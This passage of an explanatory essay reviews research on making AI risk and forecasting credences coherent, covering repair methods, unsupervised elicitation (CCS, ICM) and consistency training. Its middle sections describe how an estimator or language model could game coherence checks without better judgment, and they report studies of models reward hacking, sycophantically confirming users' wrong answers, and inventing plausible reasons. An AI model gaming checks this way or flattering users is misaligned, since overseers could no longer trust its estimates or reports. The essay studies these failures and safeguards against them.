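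The expected-evidence repair looks more promising. For a question such as whether a bill will pass, the program adds a second question, such as whether a certain senator will support it. It collects estimates of the probability of the senator's support and of the bill's chances with and without that support, then reconciles these with the direct estimate. After four rounds, the average violation was lower on all ten checks, and the Brier score improved from 0.185 to 0.173. Paleka and colleagues did not consider this clear evidence that the repair improves forecasts. They suggest comparing the method with a model that reasons about the related questions before answering, since considering more information might by itself account for the improvement.

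### Using the reasons behind the numbers

Yuan and colleagues tried to work out which probability to change by giving the repairing model the forecaster's reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 expanded each question into a group of about seven by writing related questions, including the negation, alternative outcomes and a series of broader and narrower events. GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately and recorded its reasons for and against. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the questions, forecasts and reasons in a group and produced a revised probability for each question.

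The smaller model was trained on past questions to predict outcomes while keeping related forecasts consistent and staying close to the original forecasts. The test used 1,587 later questions, some from prediction markets and the rest from public datasets such as economic statistics. The table shows how much each method changed the Brier score on the original questions and the violations across each group. "Sum violations" occur when probabilities that should add up to 1 do not, and "order violations" occur when a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one.

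| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Order violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, full version | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model without the consistency goal | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the reasons | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
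| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told the rules but not the reasons | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The full version improved accuracy by 9.3% and cut each kind of violation by 82% to 90%. Projection removed every violation but improved accuracy by only 2.8%, and without access to the reasons, the trained model improved accuracy by no more than projection did. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the numbers and the rules, it also removed every violation, but its forecasts became less accurate. They instructed it not to make arbitrary adjustments merely to force consistency, but it had only the questions and the original numbers as evidence for choosing better ones.

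Yuan and colleagues' method makes forecasts both more consistent and more accurate, as they intended, but the comparisons suggest that the added consistency did not cause the gain in accuracy. The gain was about the same when they dropped consistency from the training goals, and when they replaced the related questions with repeated runs of one question. The small differences in accuracy between these versions and the full one could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain depended on reading the reasons, and some of it may have come from having several attempts to read, since simply averaging ten forecasts gave a 6.6% improvement. FutureSearch's reviewer also relied on more than the rules of probability.

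Applying this method to AI risk would be harder. The smaller model learned how to weigh reasons from questions whose answers were known, and no such answers exist for catastrophes by 2070. Someone would also have to record the reasons for each credence, since a map containing only statements and numbers omits them. Written reasons could still settle some cases, such as the two Good Judgment reviewers whose overall probabilities equalled their credences in disempowerment. If their notes showed that they had estimated disempowerment on its own, that credence would need to change. If the notes instead described catastrophes that skip a premise, neither number would need repair.

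## Ways to pass the check without judging better

An estimator who knows how a coherence test works can pass it without thinking harder about AI. This matters for people filling in a map, but more for language models, because developers could reward a model for passing and the model might learn such shortcuts by itself.

### Shortcuts on an AI risk map

The simplest shortcut, answering 50% to every question, passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, including those for negation, implication, "and" and "or". The answers in those checks fit a single probability distribution, in which one coin toss decides every claim. The shortcut fails on a chain of conditional premises such as Carlsmith's, where six answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%, not the 50% it gives for the conclusion.

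A slightly more careful estimator can fix that by treating each basic claim as a separate coin toss and calculating all other probabilities from those. For example, the conclusion gets 1.6% and "premise 1 or premise 2" gets 75%. These answers contain no information about AI, but they pass all ten checks and any other coherence test.

Another shortcut is to choose the conclusion's probability first and then set a premise to match. Suppose an estimator accepts Carlsmith's first five credences, which multiply to 5.4%, but has already decided that the risk of catastrophe is 1%. Dividing 1% by 5.4% gives 18.5% for the last premise, and the map passes. But the map now implies that if AI systems permanently took power from nearly all of humanity, there is a more than 80% chance that this would not be an existential catastrophe. The estimator may never have considered whether that is plausible.

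Working backwards is sometimes right, because someone with good independent reasons for the 1% should doubt at least one premise. But the division doesn't show which one, and the last premise changed here only because it was still blank.

Estimators can also pass the check by deleting redundant credences. Carlsmith's two totals conflict only because he added a three-step version of his argument in an appendix. Without it, a checker would have had nothing to compare. Deleting a credence can never increase the arbitrage profit, so ranking estimators by coherence would favour those who publish the fewest numbers.

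In a less visible version, the form still has a box for the conclusion's probability, but the estimator enters the product of the premise probabilities, as at least two of Good Judgment's reviewers almost certainly did. The residual is then zero whatever the premises are, and nobody finds out whether the estimator would have given a different number, such as 20%, before seeing them.

Finally, an estimator who sees all the questions together can use arithmetic to make the answers add up. Suppose a language model must give the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the chance of one caused mainly by power-seeking, by misuse or by an accident, the only three options. With all four questions in one prompt, it might choose 8% for the total and split it into 5%, 2% and 1%. With each question in a separate prompt, it might still say 8% for the total but give 6%, 5% and 4% for the causes, which add up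 to 15%. GPT-OSS-120B may have made its answers fit together in a similar way when it was given all 14 stock questions at once.

### Contrast-consistent search

Developers can measure consistency without knowing any correct answers, which makes it an attractive training signal for subjects like AI risk. Paleka and colleagues suggest training models on their measures, but warn that a model could "Goodhart" them. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it.

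An early attempt to learn from consistency alone already had this weakness. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It looks for a model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. The model reads each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". CCS then fits a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true. If the two versions get probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the probe should minimise the total over all questions of

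(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 50% every time, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question that mentions China, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms are zero and the probe gets the best possible score, even though it detects only whether a question mentions China.

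The proof shows that such probes exist, not that CCS will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they added a sentence to each film review saying that someone called Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and did badly at telling whether the review itself was positive. In another, they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", and many CCS probes learned to distinguish the two endings perfectly. They also note that a standard statistical method with no consistency condition was about 97% as effective as CCS in the original tests. The consistency condition may therefore have contributed little to CCS's success.

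These experiments used very old models, but the proof doesn't depend on the model. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is imitating. An AI risk map has the same problem, because a committed pessimist's credences can be as consistent as a committed sceptic's.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by asking for more than logical consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a collection of claims as true or false and scores the whole set of labels by

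α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

The score rewards mutual predictability and penalises contradictions, and the constant α sets the balance between them. Mutual predictability is high if the model can confidently predict each label from all the others. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same maths problem that are both labelled true. The search begins with a few random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that doesn't.

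Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on ICM's labels, and it was 90.9% accurate on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. A Llama model they trained on the correct labels was 92.0% accurate. When the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy and human workers' labels gave 65.5%.

In ICM, the equivalent of answering 50% to everything is giving every claim the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the others. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions, this happened almost every time when the task was comparing responses, but rarely on TruthfulQA. They conclude that logical consistency mainly prevents this outcome, and that most of the success comes from mutual predictability.

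*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), explains where the accuracy comes from. They call a set of answers coherent if the model assigns the whole set a high probability, which is different from satisfying the probability axioms. They argue that the model already absorbed the missing supervision from its original training text. They also prove that, among methods that penalise complicated sets of answers, starting with the closest approximation to the process that produces the true answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy.

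The method should therefore work well where the model has already learned most of what it needs, and badly elsewhere. To demonstrate a failure, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. ICM did no better than guessing at which poems this reader would like, because nothing in the model's training connected poetic quality with the sun. A model's training data includes many arguments about catastrophe by 2070 but no outcomes, so the credences that are most predictable to the model may simply be those of the most familiar point of view.

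Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, a relative of ICM that needs less compute, and several other methods under less favourable conditions. Given statements by politicians and other public figures, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. Another test mixed maths solutions with political value judgments. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the values, but none did this reliably. AI risk maps combine both difficulties, because opinions about AI tend to divide into camps and Carlsmith's last premise is largely a value judgment.

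### Proposals to train for consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to train models for consistency much more widely. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss a model that changes its answer to a maths question when the user expresses an opinion. They propose scoring groups of related answers as well. In one version, training maximises

(ordinary score) + λ × (average consistency),

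where a consistent group counts as 0, an inconsistent one as −1, and λ sets how much consistency matters. They recognise that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that it says nothing useful. For this reason they would keep the ordinary score, which rewards helpful and specific answers, or limit how far training can move the model from its starting point.

Errors that stay the same when the wording changes are harder to prevent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that they had taught to misbehave. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. But it usually increased sycophancy, which they measured by whether the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Sycophancy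 fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies with the wording and strengthens behaviour that doesn't. Their methods reward agreement between different samples, formats or prompts, and none uses the probability axioms. Still, a model that reliably adopts its user's view of AI risk could also give coherent credences, and a consistency reward would not penalise it for adopting that view.

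Andrews's proposal is the closest to the tests on argument maps. It relies on representation theorems, which prove that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some probability distribution, utility function or both could explain it. De Finetti's theorem is one, and its arbitrage profit would be the training penalty. Andrews describes similar penalties for choices. One uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat to test whether a model's purchases at different prices could all maximise the same utility function. Andrews and Sarkar add that the linear program scores a whole set of answers exactly, so it may give a less noisy reward than another trained model would.

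A penalty based on the full test leaves no gaps between checks for a model to exploit. But the estimator who treats every premise as a coin toss would still get a penalty of zero. Andrews accepts that the probabilities and goals behind perfectly coherent behaviour "could be terrible", and recommends the penalties only to supplement other training signals.

### How well the safeguards work

Paleka and colleagues argue that a bad forecaster can easily pass one check, but that passing many different checks should be difficult without a consistent model of the world. This is plausible for a forecaster that answers every question separately and doesn't know which others are coming. The results for their own repair program, ArbitrageForecaster, fit this argument, because it became reliably more consistent only on the checks it used for repairs. But a consistent model of the world can be wrong or,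 like the coin tosses, uninformative. A varied set of checks can therefore expose an estimator who has no settled view, but it can't show whether a settled view is mistaken.

Asking each question separately makes it harder to copy the product or split a total, provided that people judge the conclusion before they see the premises. But if the question about the conclusion lists Carlsmith's six steps, a careful person or a reasoning model may still estimate each step and multiply. If the question instead asks only about a catastrophe from power-seeking AI, any answer above the product could be explained by ways the catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false.

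Held-out checks are checks the estimator has not been trained on. A developer might train a model on negations and paraphrases, then test it on chains of premises. A good result would suggest the model had learned something more general than how to make two numbers add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues also suggest choosing checks at random during training, which would cover many kinds with little computation. Held-out checks offer less protection if developers keep using the scores to decide which version to release, because they are then selecting for those checks too.

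An adversary can look for contradictions that an estimator is likely to have missed. Paleka and colleagues propose an AI agent that writes checks the forecaster is likely to fail, and Andrews proposes a second model that learns from earlier penalties which problems to try next. He would also ask each question in several wordings and count any disagreement as a violation.

An adversary who had seen the map could expose the estimator who solved backwards for 18.5%. That map gives a 5.4% chance that humanity permanently loses power and a 1% chance that this happens and is a catastrophe, which implies a 4.4% chance that it happens without being a catastrophe. The adversary could ask about that last outcome in a separate session. If the estimator says 0.5%, the gap gives a logarithmic profit of about 0.02, twice the threshold that Paleka and colleagues use. An estimator who believes the 18.5%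 should give an answer that fits the map. The adversary can't catch the coin-toss estimator, however, because that estimator's answers don't contradict each other.

The last safeguard is to keep the original answers and record a reason for every change, including deletions. If the reason is "I lowered premise 6 because the total looked too high", readers can see that the estimator worked backwards from the total. A better reason would justify the change even if the map had already been coherent, such as "I lowered premise 6 because a civilisation of AI systems might itself be valuable", which readers can dispute.

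Estimators can invent reasons, and a model that developers reward for good explanations may become skilled at inventing them. Pres and colleagues warn that people are especially easy to persuade with plausible-sounding explanations. But the record still has the first set of answers, which the estimator gave before knowing where the contradictions were. A checker should score those first answers and treat the revised set as a separate estimate.

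### What the two answers disagree about

The best evidence that coherence tests reveal faulty judgment comes from answers that people gave without trying to pass them. One Good Judgment reviewer put the overall risk at 15% but gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 0.4%. Unless that reviewer had different events in mind, at least one of the numbers was wrong, whatever the facts about AI. Fixing such a conflict can also improve a person's thinking. Qiu and colleagues connect their theory to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should revise their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit. ICM's results suggest that a similar process can work for language models on subjects they already know well.

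The opposing case is that estimators can remove any contradiction without learning anything, and will do so if someone rewards them for it. Experiments on forecasting models give this some support. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model to predict real outcomes and found that its arbitrage violations fell, although they had not trained it for consistency. Making GPT-4o mini more consistent, however, did not reliably improve its accuracy. Consistency may therefore be mostly a by-product of good forecasting.

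Both sides can accept these results but disagree about how good an estimator's credences are before the repair. If most are roughly right and the errors are scattered, making them agree will tend to correct the errors, but if most depend on the same mistaken assumption, it will tend to change the few that were right. For example, someone who wrongly assumes that AI will advance slowly might give low credences to the premises but a high and accurate direct estimate of the risk. Making the numbers agree would then pull the accurate estimate down. Researchers can find out which situation they are in with short-range forecasts by waiting for the outcomes. They can't do this for a catastrophe by 2070, so each side has to argue from what it already believes about the people and models making the estimates.
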